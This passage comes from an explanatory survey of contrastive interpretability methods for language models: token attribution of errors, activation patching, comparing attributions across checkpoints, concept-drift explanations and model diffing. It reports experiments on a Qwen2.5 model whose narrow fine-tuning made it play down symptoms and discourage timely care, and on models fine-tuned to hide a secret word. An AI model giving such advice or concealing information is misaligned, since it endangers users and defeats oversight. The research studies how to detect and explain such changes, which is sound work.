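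The foil is the contrast token. The researchers looked through the model's ten most likely tokens at that position and chose the highest-ranked one that would plausibly have led to a better answer. If there was none, they searched the top ten tokens of a larger Qwen3 model, and as a last resort chose a token by hand. They kept the pair only if inserting the contrast token did lead to a better answer. The target token's logit also had to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the target at least 2.7 times as likely.

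| Benchmark | Failures collected | No valid contrast token | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 36.8% | 19.6% |

The last two columns are approximate because they come from separate counts that aren't quite consistent. Other failures were excluded because the model never stopped writing, nobody could identify a first error, or the two logits were too close.

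The filter kept only about a fifth of the 926 failures, those in which one different token would have saved the answer. The results that follow cover only these cases. In some of the excluded failures, the model may have been unable to solve the task whatever token came next. Explaining those failures requires a constraint cause, a reason the correct answer was out of reach, which attribution between two available tokens cannot supply. In others, the error may have built up over many tokens. The filter cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

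For attribution, Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the logit difference at the output among the internal states one layer down, then divides each share again, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. Because the fact is an error, tokens with positive scores favoured the error and tokens with negative scores favoured the correction.

In one IFEval case, the user asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. The smallest model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and follows it with a comma instead of "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. Its score was clearly negative in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, but not in the smallest model. The researchers call this failure underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all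 four benchmarks. They also found that the model sometimes gave too much weight to an irrelevant token, especially in programming.

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input tokens' scores alone revealed what had gone wrong in most of the surviving cases. When they did not, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how the shares pass between internal states. On MATH, a substantial fraction of failures remained unexplained even with these graphs. For example, after writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, the smallest model continued with the digit 0 rather than 1. No word in the prompt explains that error, and explaining it would probably require following the arithmetic through individual units. In an appendix covering 57 failures from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, the researchers classified 23 (40%) as having no clue in the input scores.

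These proportions depend on human judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on how to classify 71% of the IFEval cases but only about half of those from MATH and EvalPlus. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of EvalPlus cases. Someone who already knows the right answer can easily find a plausible explanation in a set of coloured words. The scores themselves seem more reliable than these interpretations. In a sample of 60 failures, masking fewer than two of the top-ranked tokens, on average, was enough to remove the error. The scores also did not depend heavily on the choice of foil. When the researchers tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same.

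Researchers can also test the same pair of tokens on other models. On IFEval prompts that the smallest model failed, larger Qwen3 models usually preferred the contrast token, and the words of the instruction now counted against the wrong token. Where the larger models still preferred the wrong token, their scores looked almost the same as the smallest model's. Tan and colleagues also tracked early mistakes by Olmo-3-7B-Think through 12 later checkpoints, and the average preference for the wrong token declined steadily.

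### Minimal pairs

When the foil is the model's output after a different text, researchers use near-identical inputs, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", which linguists call a minimal pair. Pairs in BLiMP usually keep the input the same and vary the continuation. For example, "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear" differ only in the verb. Such a pair gives a fact and a foil for one input, which suits token attribution, whereas a pair with different subjects gives two inputs, each with its own outcome.

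Changing one word may change more than one property of the input. "Key" can be an adjective, as in "the key question", but "keys" can't, and a model might respond to that difference rather than to number. Repeating the test with other nouns, such as "report" and "picture", makes this less likely, and BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each pattern. Even a perfect set of pairs shows only which property of the input matters, not where the network stores the noun's number or how that information reaches the verb.

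### Activation patching between two runs

Researchers use activation patching to find out. A language model computes a list of numbers, its internal state, for every token in every layer. Patching copies one of these states from one run into another. With the two cabinet phrases, it works as follows:

1. Choose two inputs with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Fix the measure as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
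2. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save all its internal states. Suppose the difference is 1.3.
3. Run it on "The key to the cabinet". Suppose the difference is −1.7.
4. Run the second phrase again, but overwrite the state at one position in one layer with the saved state from the first phrase. Let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record the new difference. If it is 0.7, the patch has moved it by 2.4 out of a possible 3.0, or 80%.
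6. Repeat this for the other positions and layers.

The results are trivial at both ends of the network. Overwriting the state of "key" before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word, so it moves the difference by 100%. After the last layer, only the state at "cabinet" has an effect, because the model predicts the next token from there. The layers in between are more informative. If patching "key" stops having an effect after layer 10 and patching "cabinet" starts to have one there, the network probably transfers the noun's number from "key" to "cabinet" at about that depth.

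The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from the plural run into the singular run tests whether that state is enough to change the verb. Copying the singular run's state into the plural run tests whether the plural run depends on the state being replaced. If the network stores the noun's number in two places, patching either one into the singular run may be enough to produce "are", yet overwriting only one in the plural run may have little effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss this.

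The two tokens in the measure should stay the same across interventions. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses the reference answer and its strongest rival, and fixes both before intervening. Choosing the rival again after each intervention could introduce a different token and make the measurements less smooth. The fixed pair also works when the model answers incorrectly, because it measures the effect of an intervention rather than whether the model was right.

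A patch is stronger evidence than an attribution because it changes the computation, whereas a gradient only estimates what a change would do. But a thorough search takes many runs. Maka and colleagues needed thousands of evaluation runs for their attention-head interventions on a model with only 1.7 billion weights, and they saved more than 96% of the computation by using contrastive gradients to draw up a shortlist. A suitable second input can also be hard to find. It is easy to find one for the cabinet phrase, but it is not obvious what to change in a 12,000-token GAIA2 task so that the model succeeds and everything else stays comparable. Developers can copy states between two checkpoints in much the same way, and then both runs can use the same text.

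### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Patching begins with two complete inputs. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, studies how the difference between two inputs develops while a model receives more and more of both. Take a photograph of a cow on grass and the same cow on sand. Both start as the same blurred image and become sharper in step. At each stage t, subtract the model's score for "cow" on sand from its score on grass:

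r(t) = score(grass, t) − score(sand, t)

The final value, d, compares the two complete pictures. If the size of d exceeds a chosen threshold, the background has a real effect. Earlier responses with the same sign as d then count as evidence, and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If the size of d is below the threshold, all responses count as fragility, because the model reacted to a difference that hardly matters once the pictures are complete. Evidence, contradiction and fragility always add up to the average size of the response.

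Suppose that for one pair of pictures, r is −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 at four equally weighted stages. The average size of r is 0.2, of which 0.175 is evidence and 0.025 is contradiction. For another pair, r is 0.3, −0.3, 0.2 and 0. The average size is again 0.2, but all of it is fragility, so reporting only the average size would hide the difference between the two pairs.

Lei You tested this split with 72 image classifiers on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs whose backgrounds can be changed while the object stays the same. The test compared cases with nearly the same average response but different behaviour, such as switching to the class that goes with the new background. In 96.4% of cases, the largest of the three quantities matched a behaviour that was present, compared with 35.0% for size alone. A single number gives no basis for choosing among three categories, and 35% is close to what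 guessing would achieve, so the gap is less impressive than it looks.

Other results are mixed. Evidence scored 0.930 at identifying the pictures for which a new background disrupted the prediction, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the plain difference between the complete pictures scored 0.960, so the intermediate stages added nothing to this task. The intermediate stages were more useful for pairs in which the background seemed harmless. Fragility scored 0.878 at identifying which of these pairs would react to other kinds of damage to the background, compared with 0.433 for the average size.

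Fragility also depends heavily on how the pictures are revealed. When Lei You revealed them region by region instead of sharpening them gradually, fragility more than quadrupled, although evidence hardly changed. A fragility figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the input was revealed. Lei You does not claim that the three quantities identify hidden causes. The tests cover images and tables, and applying the method to text such as "The keys to the cabinet" would first require a definition of a partly revealed sentence.

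### The smallest formula that separates two cases

With scores and patches, the researcher still has to put the difference into words. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) uses logic to derive a statement of the difference directly. The method takes a description of two cases and a formula for each outcome, and returns three formulas: one that holds only in the first case, one that holds only in the second, and a shared context. Each case's own formula, together with the context, must guarantee its outcome and exclude the other. The method selects the solution with the smallest total length and breaks ties by choosing the largest shared context.

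For the toy model of the two cabinet phrases, the answer contrasts "head noun plural" with "head noun singular" in the context "a verb is due". It omits the number of the last noun because neither outcome depends on it. Unlike Miller's definition, the one from Geibinger and colleagues keeps what the two cases share, since "head noun plural" alone would not guarantee "are" where no verb is due. It also requires the shortest sufficient answer, whereas Miller's requires the largest admissible pair. A short answer is easier to use, but it may leave out a second difference that matters.

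Some versions cover a foil that never happened, where "smallest" can mean either the smallest change to the input or the shortest reasons for the two outcomes. Suppose a program classifies any bird with a beak pouch as a pelican. It classifies a bird as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or a white body with webbed feet. A large white bird with webbed feet and a pouch counts as a pelican. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. But if the aim is to give the shortest reasons, the explanation is that a seagull would have had no pouch, been small and had a grey wing. This adds a change the bird didn't need, because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet".

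The guarantees are strict, but the method needs a formula for the whole classifier. Geibinger and colleagues applied it to small decision trees, at most four levels deep, that classify flowers, wine and glass. They also prove that the main versions of the problem belong to a complexity class that computer scientists believe is even harder than NP-complete problems. Nobody can write a large language model as a short logical formula, so researchers could apply the method only to a simplified description of the model, whose accuracy would be in doubt, as with the cabinet toy.

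### When one token cannot stand for an answer

Most of these methods reduce the outcome to one number, often the difference between the model's scores for two tokens. That is fine for "are" and "is", but people usually want to know why the model gave a whole answer. Suppose a chatbot responds to a question about painkillers with "I can't advise on medication" rather than "Take the lower dose". Explaining why the model preferred "I" to "Take" as the first token does not explain the refusal, because "I" could also have begun "I would take the lower dose". Comparing "can't" with "would" as the second token is better, but it only covers answers that begin with "I".

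Attribution also becomes harder further into the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this effect by asking one model 120 questions and limiting its answers to 16 tokens. When all earlier tokens could receive a score, the model's own words received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" but don't explain why the translation says "noir" rather than "blanc". To explain that choice, one has to hold the French words fixed and score only the English ones, which points to "black".

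Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt didn't matter because the model's own words have high scores. Someone investigating an invented fact in a summary could easily make this mistake and try to change how the model generates text, when the problem was in the source document.

One alternative is to score the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it, and attributes that sum to the input. *DeltaTrace* (2026) also scores a whole response or any part of it. It masks selected words of the prompt and divides the resulting change in the score among them. This contrast between the prompt and its masked version shows which words supported the answer, but not why the model gave this answer rather than another.

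To ask that about complete answers, one could subtract answer B's score from answer A's. Everything before the first difference cancels, just as "The" did in the cabinet example. After that point, each answer has its own preceding words, so the scores no longer cancel as fully. Longer answers also tend to score lower simply because they multiply more probabilities. "Take the lower dose" is only one of many ways to give the same advice, so a model could score a particular refusal higher than that sentence and still be more likely to give advice than to refuse.

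Tan and colleagues suggest comparing phrases or reasoning steps instead of tokens, particularly for errors that build up gradually. This seems sensible for mathematical solutions, where a wrong step often has a clear replacement. For a refusal or a change in tone, researchers would first have to decide which answers count as the foil. Two teams that decide differently may get different explanations of the same response.

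## Comparing attributions before and after a model is changed

Suppose the chatbot that now refuses to answer a question about painkillers answered it before its last update. A researcher can score each word of the question by how much it favours the refusal, but the words may have had the same scores before the update. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an explanation of one checkpoint cannot show what changed between two, and that researchers should instead explain the difference, using evidence from both models. They call this approach comparative explainable AI, or Δ-XAI.

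### From a checkpoint sequence to a comparative explanation

A checkpoint sequence is a list of models M₀, M₁, ..., M_T in which an intervention I turns each model into the next, so that M_t = I_t(M_{t−1}). The intervention may be fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised data set), a larger network or a new prompt. A metric B measures some behaviour of each model, such as how often it refuses. A behavioural shift occurs at step t if

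‖B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})‖ > ε

where the threshold ε depends on the metric and the application. The model before the shift is the reference model, M_pre, and the model after it is M_post.

In Ciaperoni and colleagues' example, M₀ answers medical questions, M₁ is the same model after fine-tuning on medical facts, and M₂ is M₁ with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. When users describe an emergency, the three models tell them to call for help 80%, 90% and 20% of the time, respectively. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, the drop from M₁ to M₂ counts as a behavioural shift, but the rise from M₀ to M₁ does not.

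M₁ and M₂ have the same weights but differ in their input, so "checkpoint" has a broader meaning here than a saved copy of a model. Researchers could study the difference with the methods for near-identical inputs.

The threshold applies only to neighbouring checkpoints. If five updates in a row each lowered the rate by 15 points, none would count as a shift, although the rate would have fallen by 75 points. Developers who save checkpoints often should therefore also compare each one with a fixed reference model. An overall rate also may not show changes that offset each other. If it rises from 80% to 90%, the model could be newly right on 15 prompts in 100 and newly wrong on 5.

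An explainer Φ takes a model, and often an input as well, and returns an explanation e. A comparative explainer Φ_Δ takes the explanations of both models and returns a third:

e_Δ = Φ_Δ(e_post, e_pre)

If the explanations are lists of token scores, the simplest comparative explainer subtracts one list from the other. For an emergency prompt, "mild" and "wait" might have high scores in M_post alone. The subtraction might show that "mild" has gained weight since M_pre, while "chest pain" and "shortness of breath" have lost weight. A word with the same score in both models cancels out, as Lipton's difference condition requires.

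### What a comparison should provide

Ciaperoni and colleagues list ten desiderata, which they group by purpose.

| Purpose | Desideratum | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | D1. Aligned measurement space | Examine both checkpoints with the same prompts and settings |
| | D2. Localisation | Link the shift to particular layers, attention heads or circuits |
| | D3. Contrastive relevance | Highlight differences that accompany the shift, not those that also occur without it |
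| Validity | D4. Robustness | Get the same result with reworded prompts and repeated runs |
| | D5. Specificity | Use placebo controls to separate this shift from general drift in training |
| Actionability | D6. Causal verifiability | State hypotheses that an intervention could refute |
| | D7. Operability | Identify a few things that developers can change without much damage elsewhere |
| Monitoring | D8. Onset localisation | Find out at which checkpoint the cause first appears |
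| | D9. Traceability | Record the data, prompts and settings behind every claim |
| | D10. Clarity and calibrated claims | Be intelligible, and keep correlations apart from the results of interventions |

These are guiding principles rather than strict requirements, and no single family of methods covers them all. Ciaperoni and colleagues write that comparing attributions supports D1, D3 and D10. For a causal test (D6), they turn to interventions such as activation patching.

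D3 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because fine-tuning on almost any text will probably change some scores. If an equally long update on harmless text raises the score of "mild" just as much, that rise doesn't explain why the medical advice became dangerous. Checking this takes a third model, the placebo required by D5, in addition to the two checkpoints being compared.

### Is one checkpoint enough?

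Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that running an ordinary attribution method on the new model, or asking the model to explain itself, can address why it behaves as it does but not what an update added, reused or amplified inside it. They make this point in reply to the objection that these existing tools are enough. A model's account of its own reasoning may also read well without matching the computation behind it.

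This reply works against anyone who examines only the new model, but it is weaker against someone who applies an ordinary method to each model and compares the results. By definition, a comparative explainer takes only the two separate explanations as input, so it cannot add information that they lack. The framework mainly helps by requiring the same method, prompts and settings for both models.

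It is important to use the same attribution method before and after a model is changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A team that switched methods could therefore report a large change in a model that had not changed.

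For some purposes, examining a single checkpoint is enough. A company that only wants to stop dangerous answers needs to know what causes them now. It hardly matters whether the update introduced that cause or failed to remove it.

Another objection is that behavioural tests are enough because they already show when a model's answers change. Ciaperoni and colleagues respond that tests detect a shift only after it has happened, whereas an explanation could help developers predict and prevent the next one. They want companies to compare checkpoints this way before releasing major updates to high-stakes systems. Their hope is reasonable, but they give no example of a comparative explanation that predicted a later shift.

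### Explaining drift in the data

A group at Bielefeld University had worked for several years on the related problem of explaining concept drift, mostly with much smaller models. Concept drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, for example because sensors age or customers want different things.

Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, begin by looking for data points that are typical of one period. They score each point x by

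i(x) = 1 − H(p_x) / log |T|

Here p_x gives the probability that x came from each period, H is the entropy of those probabilities (a measure of uncertainty), and |T| is the number of periods. With two periods, a point that is equally likely in both scores 0, one with a 90% chance of coming from the later period scores about 0.53, and one that occurs in only one period scores 1. The method then multiplies the score by how common the point is, so that rare points don't dominate, and pairs each resulting example with a similar one from another period.

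*Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Artelt and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier that distinguishes data from before and after the drift. It explains the classifier with counterfactuals, which are inputs that differ as little as possible from the original but get a different classification. If someone puts up a building in view of a webcam, a good explanation of the drift is a pair of similar pictures, one with the building and one without.

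In one test, the stream contained images of the handwritten digits 1, 3 and 4 before the drift and 7, 8 and 4 after it. The explanations involved only 1, 3, 7 and 8, which is correct because 4 appeared in both periods. In another test, the researchers damaged one feature in a set of weather records and checked whether the explanations identified it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method scored 1.00 when they set the feature to zero, 0.90 when they shifted its values and 0.87 when they added noise.

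These explanations concern the data, but the drift may not have affected a model trained on the data. For example, the new building may not affect a program that counts cars in the webcam pictures. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022) therefore explain the change in the model directly. They track permutation feature importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens a model's performance. *Conceptualizing Concept Drift* (Roberts, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) still explains the data, but describes the drift in terms of concepts, which suit images better than single pixels do.

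### The same answer for different reasons

Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, use counterfactuals to compare two versions of a model. They define an adaptation as a new model that fits some new data while staying as close as possible to the old one. The two versions will then agree on most inputs, so a list of their disagreements may be short and uninformative. Artelt and colleagues instead select inputs that both models classify correctly, and compare how each input would have to change for each model to give a different answer.

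Suppose two models assess a loan applicant by two features, with values 2 and 1. The old model's score is the first feature alone. The new model's score is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Both approve the loan if the score is positive, and both give this applicant a score of 2. But the smallest change that brings the applicant to the borderline is different:

| | Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 |
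|---|---|---|
| Old model | −2.0 | 0 |
| New model | −1.2 | −1.6 |

The cosine of the angle between these two changes is 0.6, the same as that between the models' weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Artelt and colleagues prove that the two cosines are equal for linear models in general, so here we can use the counterfactuals to calculate exactly how far the weights have turned. Complex models are only approximately linear, and only close to a given input.

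In the experiments, the researchers usually created the drift themselves and knew roughly what the explanations should contain. For instance, they split data on house prices by the level of nitrogen oxides, then fitted one model to the part with low levels and another to all the data. The counterfactuals of the two models differed almost only in nitrogen oxides.

In *Contrasting Explanations for Understanding and Regularizing Model Adaptations* (2022), Artelt and colleagues ran a later test on German credit data, training one model on applicants aged up to 35 and another on applicants of all ages. More worryingly, the second model would have approved some rejected applicants if they had asked for a larger loan. When the researchers repeated the adaptation with selected counterfactuals as extra training examples, to keep the old explanations valid, such cases almost disappeared. They acknowledge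 that they never define "different reasoning" precisely.

This work covers changes that the definition of a behavioural shift leaves out. If B is the approval rate and it hasn't changed, there is no shift to explain, even if the grounds for approval are now unacceptable. Developers who wait for a shift before comparing explanations will miss these changes.

### When two attributions may be subtracted

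The difference between two counterfactuals isn't itself a counterfactual, but the difference between two sets of token scores can have an exact meaning, depending on the method. It does for integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced and Ciaperoni and colleagues use.

Integrated gradients compare an input x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. The baseline could be a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the gradient along the way. If F is the model's output, the score of input i is

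IGᵢ(F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness.

Let D be the change that an update makes to the output, so D(x) = F_post(x) − F_pre(x). The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, and the same is true of integrals. Therefore

IGᵢ(F_post) − IGᵢ(F_pre) = IGᵢ(D)

Subtracting the two lists of scores gives the same result as attributing the change directly. By completeness, the differences add up to

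Σᵢ IGᵢ(D) = D(x) − D(x′)

This is the change in the model's output at the input minus the change in its output at the baseline. It equals the change in behaviour only if the update left the output at the baseline unchanged. Suppose the output measures how strongly a model prefers "call an ambulance" to "wait and see". Here are some invented scores for a prompt about mild chest pain.

| | M_pre | M_post | Difference |
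|---|---|---|---|
| "mild" | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| "chest pain" | 1.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| The rest | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sum of the scores | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Output at the baseline | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Output at the input | 2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The preference changed by −3.0, but the token scores account for only −2.0. The remaining −1.0 is a change in the model's preference when it receives no information. It would be there whatever the user wrote, so no word in the prompt explains it. A chart that shows only the token scores would leave out a third of the change.

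The easiest remedy is to report the change in output at the baseline alongside the scores. Another is to choose a baseline at which both models give the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but an input that is neutral for the old model may not be neutral for the new one. The baseline can also be a real prompt, such as one about a mild headache. The differences in scores then explain how the update changed the gap between the model's outputs on the two prompts.

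The identity holds only if both runs use the same input, the same baseline and the same kind of output. If a researcher attributes each model's own answer, the two outputs are scores for different texts, so their difference does not measure how the update changed the score of any one text. Fine-tuning may also change the numbers that represent each word. The identity still holds with a baseline of zeros if the researcher adds up the scores for each word, because the table of these numbers can be treated as the model's first layer.

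Several other methods share some or all of these properties.

| Method | Do the differences attribute the change itself? | Do they add up to D(x) − D(x′)? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, or another fixed path | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values with the same reference | Yes | Yes |
| Erasure, plain gradients | Yes | No |
| A path chosen separately for each model | Not in general | Yes |
| Scores rescaled to a total of 1 for each model | No | No |

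To compute Shapley values, researchers replace the baseline values with the real ones, one feature at a time, and average each feature's effect over every possible order. The baseline also has to stay the same for both models. If researchers fill in missing features from the old data for one model and from the new data for the other, the difference in attributions will reflect the change in the data as well as the change in the model.

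Rescaling two attribution charts to make them look comparable can hide a real change. If an update halves every score, the rescaled charts are identical. Using only the magnitude of each gradient causes another problem. Subtracting one model's attributions from the other's no longer gives the attribution for the difference in their outputs, because magnitudes discard the gradients' direction.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation, which Tan and colleagues used, and the similar method DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function. Training can arrive at different weights for the same function, so a difference in scores between two checkpoints may reflect how they arrange their calculations. That could interest someone studying the mechanism, but it wouldn't explain a change in behaviour.

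Two methods with both properties can still give different attributions. Suppose the old model always outputs 0 and the new one outputs the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for each, integrated gradients attribute the whole change to the first input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. The subtraction is valid in both cases, but because the results can differ, a claim that an update made a model rely more on a certain word should always name the method.

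### An experiment with bad medical advice

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate their framework with Qwen2.5, a language model with 24 layers and 0.5 billion weights. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts, it plays down symptoms and discourages timely care. The set-up comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes much broader misbehaviour. They compare the model before and after fine-tuning on 15 prompts that ask for medical advice.

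They began with integrated gradients, using a baseline of zeros. For one prompt, which they present as representative, "mild" and "headache" had higher attribution scores in the fine-tuned model. They interpret this as linking the bad advice to the influence of words that describe symptoms.

They attributed the log-likelihood of the original model's answer in both models. Using the same output makes it valid to subtract the scores, but the result is harder to interpret. If the scores are signed, a higher score for "mild" means that the word now supports the old, safer answer more strongly, which doesn't fit the idea that "mild" leads the new model to play down symptoms. It would be better to attribute the log-likelihood of the new answer minus that of the old one in both models. They also don't report the change at the baseline, so it is unclear how much of the total change the scores account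 for.

Next, they measured how similar the two models' internal states were in each layer. The states hardly differed in the early layers but diverged in the last three, most of all in the third from the end. This evidence is correlational, and they note that such measures can miss small changes that matter a lot for behaviour. Other model-diffing methods examine changes inside the network in more detail.

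They then tested the third-to-last layer with activation patching. While the fine-tuned model was writing, they replaced its internal state after this layer with the state the original model computed for the same text. Its answers became more similar to the original model's.

The state after layer 22 carries the results of all the layers before it, so this result doesn't single out layer 22 as the source of the harmful change. If the patch covers every token, only the last two layers of the fine-tuned model still affect the next word, so the patch would work just as well if the change were in layer 5. Patching after each layer in turn would help narrow down where the change is. Similarity to the old answers also doesn't measure safety, because an answer can closely resemble the original and still omit the sentence that tells the user to see a doctor.

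Finally, they tried activation steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed direction in a model's internal state while the model writes. To find the direction, they trained a simple classifier to tell apart the two models' answers to 400 prompts. It was right more than 95% of the time. In the example they show, subtracting this direction turned clearly unsafe advice into something more reasonable. But the classifier only had to distinguish the two models, so it may have learned any consistent difference between their answers, including length or tone.

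The experiment falls short of the standards that Ciaperoni and colleagues set out in the same paper. They recommend patching in both directions, to test whether old states suppress the bad advice in the new model and whether new states produce it in the old one. They did only the first, and mention the second as a possible further check. They also recommend placebo controls, such as patching parts of the network not suspected of causing the bad advice, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds and reworded prompts, but they report none of these. A model fine-tuned on good medical advice would be an especially useful control. If "mild" gained as much weight in that model, or the last three layers diverged as much, those changes would be a result of fine-tuning on medical text and not the reason the advice became harmful.

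## Locating the difference in activations and weights

Subtracting one checkpoint's token scores from another's shows which words gained influence in an update, but not what changed inside the network to cause this. Many researchers think an explanation should identify this internal change. If a chatbot starts refusing questions about painkillers, they want to know which part of its internal state now leads to a refusal, or which weights produce it.

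Model diffing is the search for what changed inside a network between two versions of it, and is named after the programs that list the lines in which two versions of a piece of software differ. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. The approach is appealing because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it should change the network less, and the changes should be easier to understand than the whole network. A full list of changed weights would still be far too long to read, so researchers first have to choose units in which the difference can be described briefly.

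### Subtracting internal states

The simplest method is to give both checkpoints the same text and subtract their internal states. For the token at position j, in a chosen layer,

δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tried this on models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. They worked as if they didn't know the subject and gave the models texts unrelated to it.

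1. They ran both checkpoints on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's states for the first five tokens.
2. They subtracted the states and averaged the differences over all samples, which left one list of numbers for each of the five positions.
3. They translated each list into tokens. The logit lens treats the list as if it were a final internal state and computes which tokens it favours. Patchscope puts the list in place of a token in a prompt that asks the model to repeat tokens, and records what the model produces.
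4. They steered the fine-tuned model with each list while it answered unrelated questions, and compared the answers with its training texts.

One model had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Patchscope translated its differences into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered with these differences and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning.

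The tests covered 33 models fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty were trained on invented documents containing false facts, and six on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. Another six were trained to play a guessing game in which they had to hide a word, and the last was the model that expressed a love of cats.

To avoid relying on their own reading of the tokens, the researchers asked an agent, a version of GPT-5, to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. The agent received the translated tokens and 20 pairs of steered and unsteered answers, and could send both checkpoints a limited number of further prompts. A second agent, used for comparison, received only ordinary answers to the same 20 questions. Another language model graded both agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly meant that the agent had identified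 the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required details.

| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences helped the agent more than 50 prompts did, except on the guessing-game models. Those models revealed their game when asked, so the rival agent did very well on them. The advantage persisted with a different agent or other graders, and the traces stayed readable when the original model was the pretrained one, before any chat training.

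Being able to read a subject off the difference does not show that the difference causes any behaviour. It could be a by-product that later layers ignore. To find out, Minder, Slocum and colleagues used a kind of partial patch, which replaces only the part of the fine-tuned state that lies along δ:

h̃ = P h(original) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

If states had only two numbers and δ pointed along the first, the patch would replace the first number of a fine-tuned state (5, 2) with that of the original state (1, 3), giving (1, 2). The patch made all three models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, but it made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. In those two models, replacing other directions taken from the models' own states had almost no effect. The third model was sensitive to any such replacement.

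So the models do use this direction. The researchers suspect overfitting, because every training text had the same subject and a constant push towards that subject lowered the loss. But they measured how well the models predict text, which doesn't show that the direction makes a model assert a particular false fact. A push that is present whatever the user writes also can't explain by itself why an update changed the answer to one question but not another.

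More varied training data weakened the traces, as expected if overfitting is the cause. Even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened them substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. One of the models also learned the false facts less well as a result. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace.

Researchers like to test diffing methods on narrowly fine-tuned models because they know what the methods should find. The team warns that these models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. The warning also applies to the patching experiment on medical advice, which used such a model. A developer who subtracts one general chatbot's states from another's may find nothing readable, even if the chatbots behave very differently.

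### One dictionary for two models

An average difference gives one direction per position, but an update may change many things, each relevant to different inputs. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which breaks the states of both models into features. A feature is a direction in the internal state that ideally stands for one concept, such as "the user is asking about medicine". Networks seem to represent more concepts than there are numbers in their states, so the crosscoder learns a very long dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any token.

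From the two models' states on a text, the crosscoder computes a single strength fᵢ for each feature i. The feature has a separate direction dᵢ in each model. Adding up the active features, plus a constant b, should approximately reproduce both states:

ĥ(base) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(chat) + b(chat)

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many texts:

L = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

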